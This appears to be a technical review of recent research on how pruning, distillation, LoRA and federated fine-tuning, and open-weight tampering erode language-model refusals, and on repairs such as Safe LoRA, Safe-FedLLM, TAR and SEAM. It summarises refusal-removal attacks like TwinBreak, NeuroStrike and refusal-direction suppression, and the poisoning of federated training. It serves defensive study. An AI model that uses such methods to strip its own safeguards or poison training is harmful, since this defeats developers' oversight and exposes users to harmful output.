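Li, Yi and colleagues developed Hierarchical Safety Realignment to repair a model after pruning. Attention in each layer consists of several parallel units called heads. The method disables each head in turn and measures how much the model's response to harmful requests changes. In the heads with the largest effect, it restores removed weights that score highly on examples of correct refusals and at least moderately on ordinary examples. (The paper calls them neurons, but its formulas score individual weights.)

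These are average attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, with half the weights removed by Wanda:

| Model | Original | Pruned | Repaired | Share of lost safety restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
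| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |

The repair takes very little memory because it restored only about 2 to 180 of every million weights that pruning had removed. But it usually left most of the damage in place, and the 104% figure comes from a model that had lost only three points. In the weakest result, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 gave seven fewer harmful answers out of 968. Scores on ordinary tasks rose slightly for the Qwen models and fell for the others, by at most two points. For Qwen2.5-VL, pruning with SparseGPT instead of Wanda prevented far more harm than repairing the Wanda version did.

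*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* proposes a pruning method that aims to avoid the safety damage in the first place. The method chooses which parts of the model to skip for each prompt as the model runs, and keeps the safety-critical parts active when a prompt looks adversarial. At a pruning ratio of 30%, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with unprotected dynamic pruning that used the same amount of computation. The protection depends on recognising adversarial prompts, so an attack that the detector misses would get the ordinary pruned model.

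### Training a model to rely on more of its network

If refusals depend on a few neurons, anyone who can edit an open-weight model needs to alter only those neurons to weaken them. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes a method that aims to make refusals depend on more neurons. The method identifies the neurons on which refusals most depend, switches off the most important ones, and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers, using direct preference optimization. It then switches off more of the identified neurons at regular intervals, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. At the end, it switches them all back on.

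The tests covered four models and three attacks that require full access to the weights or activations. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike remove neurons, and the third suppresses the refusal direction. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how specific and convincing the harmful answers are on average, not the share of requests that produced them. The last column gives the average success rate of ten attacks that only reword the prompt.

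| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

These improvements are large, and the method was not trained on the reworded prompts. Switching off the identified neurons accounts for much of the gain. On Gemma-2-2B, the same preference training without switching off any neurons reduced the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. Switching off all the identified neurons at once gave 0.38, and switching them off gradually gave 0.23.

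The training uses only 2,000 examples, but it updates nearly the whole model and needs a second copy of the model in memory for comparison. The largest loss on a general knowledge test was 3.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B, and Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on a science test. The models refused at most 4% of harmless prompts. That figure is probably too low, because the 100 test prompts came from the same set as 150 of the training examples.

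Unlike the developers of the quantization repairs, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested an adaptive attacker, who ran TwinBreak for 15 rounds instead of 5. The scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below those of the original models. However, the study doesn't include an attacker who designs a new attack around the defence, and it explicitly excludes attackers who fine-tune the model, which is a serious gap for open-weight models.

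### Distillation on harmless data

A student model can start with good safety training and lose some of it while learning from a teacher, even if the lessons are harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three safety-trained students on a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. Each student learned from a larger model in its own family through a LoRA adapter. The loss gave equal weight to two goals:

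L = ½ · (error on the reference answer) + ½ · D(teacher‖student)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

The researchers also varied the chat template, the set of markers that shows a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. One version of each student trained with the template and another saw the same text without it. Both then took the safety tests with the template, as in normal use. These are their attack success rates:

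| Student | Test | Before | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

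Training with the template was worse in every row. It also changed the model's refusal direction more. The cosine between the directions before and after training fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 with the template, but stayed at 0.97 or above without it. Quantization also left the cosine above 0.97 in Kadadekar's tests, so distillation with the template seems to alter refusals in a way that quantization does not.

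Little of this may be due to the teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the template, but without a teacher, gave success rates within about two points of distillation in four of the six rows. Distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench for Llama and Gemma.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their results suggest that a match between student and teacher matters more. When only one of the two used the template, success rates stayed within 2.3 points of the original for both Llama and Gemma. When neither used it, Llama's HarmBench rate rose by 17.6 points. A mismatch might protect the student simply by making the teacher harder to learn from.

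The researchers suggest training without the template and deploying with it. However, student models trained without the template improved much less at following instructions. This approach may also hide some of the damage to safety. When the researchers ran HarmBench without the template, the attack success rate against Gemma was 17.8% before distillation, 27.6% after training with the template and 34.8% after training without it. A company that controls the prompt format might accept that risk, but people who download the weights can use any format they like.

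### Learning refusals from a safer teacher

Training a model on refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They trained three smaller models to imitate those answers, then tested them on 3,150 different prompts, some in languages absent from the training set. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

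All three students gave more unsafe answers in the main run. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama-3-8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%. Repeated runs confirmed the first two increases, but Llama's was not statistically significant. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of using a LoRA adapter gave a similar result, 19.8%. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

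The researchers blame part of this on the teacher's "boundary" responses, which engaged with a sensitive topic while staying safe, such as a careful discussion of controversial history. These made up about a third of its answers. A small model may learn from them to engage with sensitive topics without learning where to stop. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, about 57% of the data, the rates fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both lower than before training. Gemma's rate, at 12.0%, was still higher than before training.

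The smaller set also meant less training, which could explain some of the improvement. Training on a random 57% of the original answers would be a fairer comparison. Training a model only on short refusals might also make it refuse harmless requests, which neither safety test would reveal.

Some of the increase in unsafe answers came from greater fluency. The original Qwen model had looked safer in Swahili partly because it rarely gave relevant, coherent answers. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were irrelevant or made no sense. That share fell by about ten percentage points after training, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

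All three students also lost between 5 and 8 points on school maths, and removing the boundary responses didn't fix this. Llama fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with the full set and to 61.5% with simple refusals alone.

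## Local fine-tuning and federated training

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as maths problems or medical questions, can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Measured effects range from no change to the loss of most refusals, depending on the model, the data and how much of the model the training changes.

### How an adapter affects refusals

A LoRA adapter changes a layer's output for an input x from Wx to (W + BA)x, where W is the layer's original weight matrix and B and A are the adapter's smaller matrices. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix had 65,536 parameters, and all the adapters together had 3.41 million, about 0.04% of the model's total.

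The adapter acts on every input, including those unrelated to its training data. The smallest possible adapter has one column b and one row a, and for a layer input x it adds b, multiplied by a·x, to the layer's output. Suppose a·x is 3 for a typical maths question, and b pushes the model towards answering directly. A harmful request with a·x = 1 then gets a third of that push, which could be enough to make the model answer if it was only narrowly going to refuse. Training on harmless data won't correct this, because the loss only measures how well the model predicts the answers in the data, and those contain no refusals.

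### Measurements on recent models

According to *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 that training a leading model on an ordinary set of instructions made it comply with more harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter on 100 or 5,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%.

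| Model and training | Attack success rate: before, 100 examples, 5,000 examples | Knowledge score: before, 100 examples, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2%, 75.4%, 71.2% | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2%, 2.4%, 44.8% | 68.6, 68.2, 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3%, 63.6%, 57.9% | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3%, 4.5%, 9.1% | 74.3, 74.2, 71.7 |

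Guo and colleagues emphasise how little data it took to break the refusals when they trained all the weights. But after 5,000 examples, that training also left Llama barely better than guessing on the knowledge test, so its owner would probably discard it. The LoRA version is more worrying in practice because it fulfilled 45% of harmful requests yet kept nearly all its knowledge, so it would pass an ordinary quality check.

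Extra safety training before fine-tuning didn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 more refusals, which cut its attack success rate to zero. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 24.5%, compared with 2.4% for the model without the extra training. Choosing harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety didn't prevent the damage either. Llama's attack success rate still exceeded 52% after all its weights were fine-tuned on 100 such examples.

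*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on four tasks with checkable answers and kept the version that did best on each task, as a practitioner would. The table shows the share of answers to 1,840 unsafe questions that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled harmful.

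| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The 48.7% and 35.8% results are probably mostly classifier errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered dangerous questions with a single letter, and the classifier labelled many of those answers unsafe. Such answers show that the model has lost its ability to converse, but they don't help anyone do harm. Apart from those two cases, the 8-billion-parameter models changed by less than 3 percentage points, and Qwen3-4B became safer.

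The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety varies with the test and the training setup. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same school maths problems that raised its harmful answers by only 1.8 points in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study. In that study, the fine-tuned model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, found surprisingly large differences after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a particular dataset affects safety.

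Results for published models are also mixed. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight relatives of the safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points. One of the eight was the pretrained model, which never had the safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Another model, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points, so the score may not be very sensitive to refusals. Relatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no safety loss on average.

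*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts in that study, but *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of them gave harmful answers 66% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. A developer can't tell whether medical training is safe or dangerous for a particular model without testing it.

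### Whether refusals are erased or inactive

Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The evidence favours the explanation that the model can still recognise these requests but no longer acts on that recognition, though several of the experiments are weaker than they look. If this explanation is right, repairing the model might take much less than teaching it to refuse again, which would be necessary if fine-tuning had erased what it had learned about refusing.

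Guo and colleagues decoded the activations after each layer into word probabilities to see which answer was more likely at that point. In the fine-tuned Llama model, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more. They then copied the activation after the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This test was almost certain to succeed because the model computes the next word directly from that activation, so copying it also copies the decision, wherever in the network the damage occurred.

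Recovery with very little data is better evidence. After a model was trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Scores on knowledge and reading tests mostly held up, but these tests wouldn't show whether the model had learned to refuse too much, which is a real possibility after training on a few refusals.

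Li, Si and colleagues looked for hidden refusals in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They suspected that reasoning training had made the models start working on a harmful request before anything could trigger a refusal. To test this, they scored weights with the pruning method Wanda and removed those that mattered for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. Harmful answers became much rarer in two models based on DeepSeek-R1, while removing a random 20% of weights had little effect.

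The comparison with random removal makes general damage a less likely explanation. But the safety examples came from AdvBench, one of the two test sets, and the researchers used results on the other, JailbreakBench, to decide how much to remove. Both choices make a good result more likely. The word "restored" also fits the DeepSeek-based models less well. According to the paper, these were not built from safety-trained models, so their hidden tendency to refuse must have come from elsewhere, perhaps pretraining or the answers they learned to imitate.

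Li and colleagues built a repair, SafeReAct, that keeps the reasoning weights. It trains a LoRA adapter with two goals:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_align + α(t/2T) · L_retain

The first loss moves the model's activations on harmful prompts towards those of the pruned model. The second keeps its activations on ordinary reasoning problems unchanged. Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and α sets the overall strength. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. The method needs harmful prompts but no written answers to them.

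| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 33% → 0% | 88% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 45% → 1% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 0% | 93% → 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 23% → 0% | 94% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | 66% → 6% | 77% → 74% |

Task accuracy means accuracy on school maths for the first four models and on medical exam questions for the last. A finance model's rate of harmful answers fell from 47% to 3%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by no more than 2 points in the models tested for this, so the repair doesn't seem to work by making models refuse everything. SafeChain, an existing method that trains on about 50,000 safe answers, used over ten times as much computation and cut the first model's maths accuracy to 63%.

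These are strong results, but they don't show that uncovering a dormant mechanism caused the improvement. The pruned model also received a reminder to avoid harmful content whenever it produced the activations used as training targets. Reminders and examples in the prompt had already reduced harmful answers without pruning, so some of the benefit may come from training the reminder's effect into the weights.

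### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized

People whose hardware has little memory often quantize a model and then train an adapter on top of it, as QLoRA does. Each adapted layer then uses Q(W) + BA, where Q(W) is the quantized weight matrix and BA is the adapter. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose substantially more safety during fine-tuning than full-precision ones. It attributes this to quantization first shifting the model away from its safe starting point and then distorting the path that training takes.

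Results from Chen and colleagues cast some doubt on that explanation, because 8-bit QLoRA did almost as much damage as 4-bit QLoRA despite its much smaller rounding errors. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the attack success rates for 8-bit and 4-bit QLoRA were 92.1% and 95.7% on Llama 2, and 70.6% and 70.9% on Gemma. But the harmful examples may do so much damage by themselves that they hide the effect of rounding.

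The proposed repair, ExSQF, sets the adapter's starting values using the rounding error and a safety-related projection, then refines the model after training. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) also proposes projecting the adapters of quantized models back onto safety-related directions. *Q-realign* (2026) instead repairs the model during quantization, after fine-tuning. The best-documented measurements of projection come from models that were not quantized to 4 bits, so they may overstate how much safety the method recovers in QLoRA models.

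### Projecting and pruning adapters

*Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced the basic method. It subtracts the weights of a pretrained model from those of its safety-trained version and uses the difference to estimate which directions matter for safety. It then projects each layer's adapter onto those directions and replaces the original adapter with the projected one if the two are too dissimilar.

For example, suppose the safety difference points along the first of two axes and an adapter's update is (0.6, 0.8). Its projection is (0.6, 0). The cosine between the update and its projection is 0.6, which is below a threshold of 0.7, so the method would discard the second component. The method needs no further training or data, but it assumes that whatever lies outside the safety directions is dangerous. The discarded component may also contain much of what the adapter learned about its task.

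Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA's effect on safety and accuracy varied a lot. On school maths, the safest Safe LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. The most accurate version lost far less accuracy, scoring 67.8%, with 3.2% harmful answers. On science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of Qwen3-8B gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%) and was less accurate (75.9% against 77.7%).

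Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, remove suspicious parts of the adapter instead of projecting them. For each layer, the method:

1. subtracts the pretrained weights from the safety-trained ones to get a table M;
2. calculates a projection P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ;
3. measures the distance d between the adapter's update and its projection;
4. converts d into a score, (s_max − s_min)/IQR · (d − average d), where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances and IQR is the spread of the middle half;
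5. deletes the adapter in the ten layers with the highest scores, leaving their original weights.

The score is less important than the paper suggests because, as published, its average and scaling are the same for every layer, so the layers with the ten highest scores are those with the ten largest distances. The method still differs from Safe LoRA, because distance depends on the size of an update and cosine similarity does not. For example, an update of (6, 4) is closer in direction to its projection than (0.6, 0.8) is, but its distance is five times as large.

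More seriously, the formula for P gives the identity matrix when M is square and invertible, which would leave every update unchanged and make all the distances zero. Llama 2's attention tables are square, so the reported results must depend on tables that aren't invertible or on an approximation that the formula doesn't show.

Ao and colleagues tested the method after training on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones, and after training on ordinary data alone. These are the attack success rates:

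| Model and training data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Safe Pruning LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, summaries and harmful data | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, summaries and harmful data | 22.5% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries and harmful data | 23.5% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-7B, summaries and harmful data | 70.5% | 33.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca and harmful data | 80.8% | 9.7% | 7.2% |
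| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca only | 25.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% |

Pruning produced summaries about as good as ordinary LoRA's, or slightly better. Its advantage over Safe LoRA was modest except on Gemma, where a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Deleting the adapters from more layers didn't help. On Llama 2, the attack success rate was 6.9% with ten layers' adapters deleted and 8.6% with twenty, although deleting all the adapters would restore the original model, which had a rate of 5.2%.

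The measurements also call for some caution. The paper used a keyword search to judge whether an attack had succeeded, and the list of refusal phrases included "Hello!" and "OpenAI". In the test with harmless data, it reports an average harmfulness score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least one of the safety figures must be wrong.

Han and Takahashi add a separate safety adapter to the fine-tuned model instead of editing its existing adapter. They extract a single direction from the safety-trained original and package it as a small adapter that works on any related model. On the Llama models, it raised average safety by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had removed, with little effect on general ability or refusals of harmless prompts. The trade-off was sharper on the Qwen models. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the adapter resists an adaptive attacker.

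### Training across many devices

Federated training lets several organisations or devices (clients) train one model without sharing their data. A server sends out the current adapter, each client trains it on local data, and the server merges the updates. The usual method, FedAvg, averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of examples. The server never sees the examples, so it can't check whether a client is training on harmful answers.

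*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) found that malicious clients could cut a model's safety rate by as much as 70%. Six existing defences improved the rate by at most 4 percentage points. Those defences generally look for updates that differ from the rest, but training on harmful answers resembles ordinary training in that both teach the model to answer fully. Retraining the merged model on automatically generated safe examples improved the safety rate by up to 69 points.

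Tao and colleagues try to catch malicious updates before the server merges them. Their system, Safe-FedLLM, uses a simple classifier trained in advance on updates labelled benign or malicious:

s = σ(a·x + c)

Here x is the change in the adapter's B tables in the first layer, rescaled to length 1. The classifier learns a and c, and σ converts the result to a probability. The server then gives each client a security factor w and merges the updates as

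W_new = W + Σ [nᵢwᵢ / Σ nⱼwⱼ] · ΔWᵢ

where nᵢ is the client's number of examples and ΔWᵢ is its update. If every w is 1, this is FedAvg. When the average factor is very low, the server skips the round.

The most effective version has each client train a second "shadow" adapter, which the server uses only for detection. If the classifier flags a share ρ of a client's training steps, the server multiplies that client's weight in the merged update by a factor of (1 − ρ)⁷. Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data, and the classifier flags half of one client's steps and none of the others'. That client's factor is 0.008, so its share of the merged update falls from 33% to 0.4%. But wrongly flagging 10% of an honest client's steps reduces its factor from 1 to 0.48.

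The main experiment had ten clients, three of which took part in each round. Three malicious clients among the ten would form a majority in about 18% of rounds, which is a problem for any defence that assumes most updates are honest. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with one pair of benign and malicious datasets. Safety is the share of answers to harmful requests that a language model judged safe, and usefulness is the first-turn MT-Bench score out of ten.

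| Malicious clients | Safety, FedAvg | Safety, shadow version | Usefulness, FedAvg | Usefulness, shadow version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8% | – | 2.72 | – |
| 20% | 20.8% | 77.3% | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| 30% | 14.8% | 77.1% | 3.18 | 3.20 |
| 40% | 7.3% | 75.0% | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 75.4% | 3.34 | 3.06 |

The shadow-adapter defence recovered essentially all the lost safety, even when half the clients were malicious. With 30% malicious clients, the best of seven existing defences scored only 20.6% for safety. The shadow adapter changed usefulness little, but the usefulness scores were poor to begin with, at around 3. On Qwen2.5-7B with 30% malicious clients, the model trained with the defence scored 96.9% for safety and 5.2 for usefulness. The defence made training about 3% longer and doubled memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

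Ye and colleagues argued that benign and malicious updates were too similar to separate. Tao and colleagues may have reached a different result because a classifier with labelled examples has an easier task than a defence that can only compare updates with one another. But they trained the classifier on examples from the same datasets that the clients later used, although they excluded overlapping samples, so it may have learned to recognise those datasets rather than malicious training in general. A fairer test would use malicious data from a source that was not used to train the classifier.

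The classifier also needs every client to start its adapter from the same random values, and a new base model may require a new classifier. The shadow version is also vulnerable to an adaptive attacker because the clients run the shadow training themselves, so the server relies on a malicious client to report it honestly.

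## Safeguards designed to survive deliberate modification

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Most repairs for fine-tuned models are useless here, because an attacker won't run them. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning only help a company that controls the fine-tuning. An open-weight model needs a defence built into the weights before release.

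Ordinary refusals are cheap to remove. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. No safeguard can stop an attacker willing to train a new model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive or to leave a successful attacker with a poor model. *Addition by Subtraction* spread refusals over more neurons, but its tests excluded attackers who fine-tune the model. TAR and SEAM are designed to resist those attackers.

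### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The software makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack will work less well, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times with different simulated attacks. The training minimises

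λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low when the attacked copy is still safe. The second keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

It may not be feasible to trace how a change to the original weights would affect the result of a 64-step attack. TAR therefore treats the attack's changes as a fixed amount added to the weights. It works out the correction that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original.

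The choice of L_TR matters a lot. Maximizing the attacker's training loss produced a model whose loss rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack and then came back down, which only delayed the attacker slightly. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked copy to have high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, entropy is 1.39 if each has a 25% chance, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. This version eventually obstructed the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

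The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous expert knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on these questions. The results after tampering are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for the other subjects.

| Subject | No defence | Best rival, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
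|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The rival methods lost most of their effect under attack, while the model protected by TAR still scored close to random guessing in two subjects out of three. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, about a quarter of its margin above random guessing, and few developers would accept that loss in a model they wanted people to use.

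The averages also make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works. TAR was less reliable against attacks that train a small adapter, and against some training speeds that differed from those simulated when the defence was built. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix such gaps, and they show that a known gap can be patched. But an attacker can look for new gaps after the weights are public, when it is too late to patch them.

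TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the original. (The paper's text gives the TAR figure as 61.7%.) TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten before any attack.

### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, lets the attacker train the model but tries to make the result useless. It relies on gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. Each points in the direction that raises its loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If an attacker takes a small step of size η against g_a, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

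−η · (g_a · g_b)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, g_a · g_b is positive, and learning to be harmful does not damage the model's general ability. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposing directions. If both have length 1 and their dot product is −0.8, a step of 0.1 towards harmful behaviour raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. Many such steps should wreck the model. But the approximation holds only for small steps near the released weights, so experiments are needed to show whether the damage continues.

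The full loss is

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

The unlearning term makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning to restore them, which has more chance to damage the model. The refusal term trains the model on refusals written by GPT-4o. Without the cosine term in the loss, attacks barely affected the model's general ability, so that term seems to cause the self-destruction.

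Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model learned harmless tasks about as well as it did without SEAM. In a more demanding test, Wang and colleagues built the defence with half of a dataset's 14 categories of harm and attacked the model with the other half.

| Strength of attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, undefended | General ability, SEAM |
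|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| 1 (gentlest) | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| 5 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became very harmful and stayed capable. The SEAM model's general ability collapsed under strong attacks, and its harmfulness score of zero probably reflects unusable text more than refusals. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general ability stays above 30. They report that no attack in their main comparison met this definition, but the gentlest attack in the table narrowly met it.

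Results were less clear when the attacker mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. In the worst case, the SEAM model's harmfulness reached 9.5, just under the cutoff, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Its general ability stayed at 50.8, so the model hadn't self-destructed, and something else in the training must have kept the harmfulness score down. SEAM also held up in a few other tests with attackers who adjusted their training. Wang and colleagues leave for future work attackers who pursue one harmful skill while deliberately preserving the model's abilities. These attackers matter most for SEAM because it works by destroying those abilities.

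### Safety training that tolerates small changes

Quantization and other routine changes don't aim at refusals, so a model might tolerate them without being able to resist an attacker. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tried to achieve this with a different way of updating the weights. Ordinary training calculates the gradient directly. Zeroth-order training estimates it by nudging all the weights in a random direction v, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the losses:

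g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

If β is 0.01 and the two losses are 1.03 and 1.01, the fraction equals 1, so the software moves the weights slightly in the direction −v. Because each update depends on the loss at nearby points instead of at the current weights, the method should favour regions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

Zeroth-order training is slow, so Liu and colleagues use it only as a finishing stage. They run 100 steps of ordinary safety training, find the layers where noise or rounding weakens safety most, and then refine only those layers. They tested the result with quantization, random noise in the weights and random noise in the activations. They did not include fine-tuning in the main experiments, so the method isn't yet a defence against deliberate tampering. These are attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench:

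| Change to the model | Original | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Noise in weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
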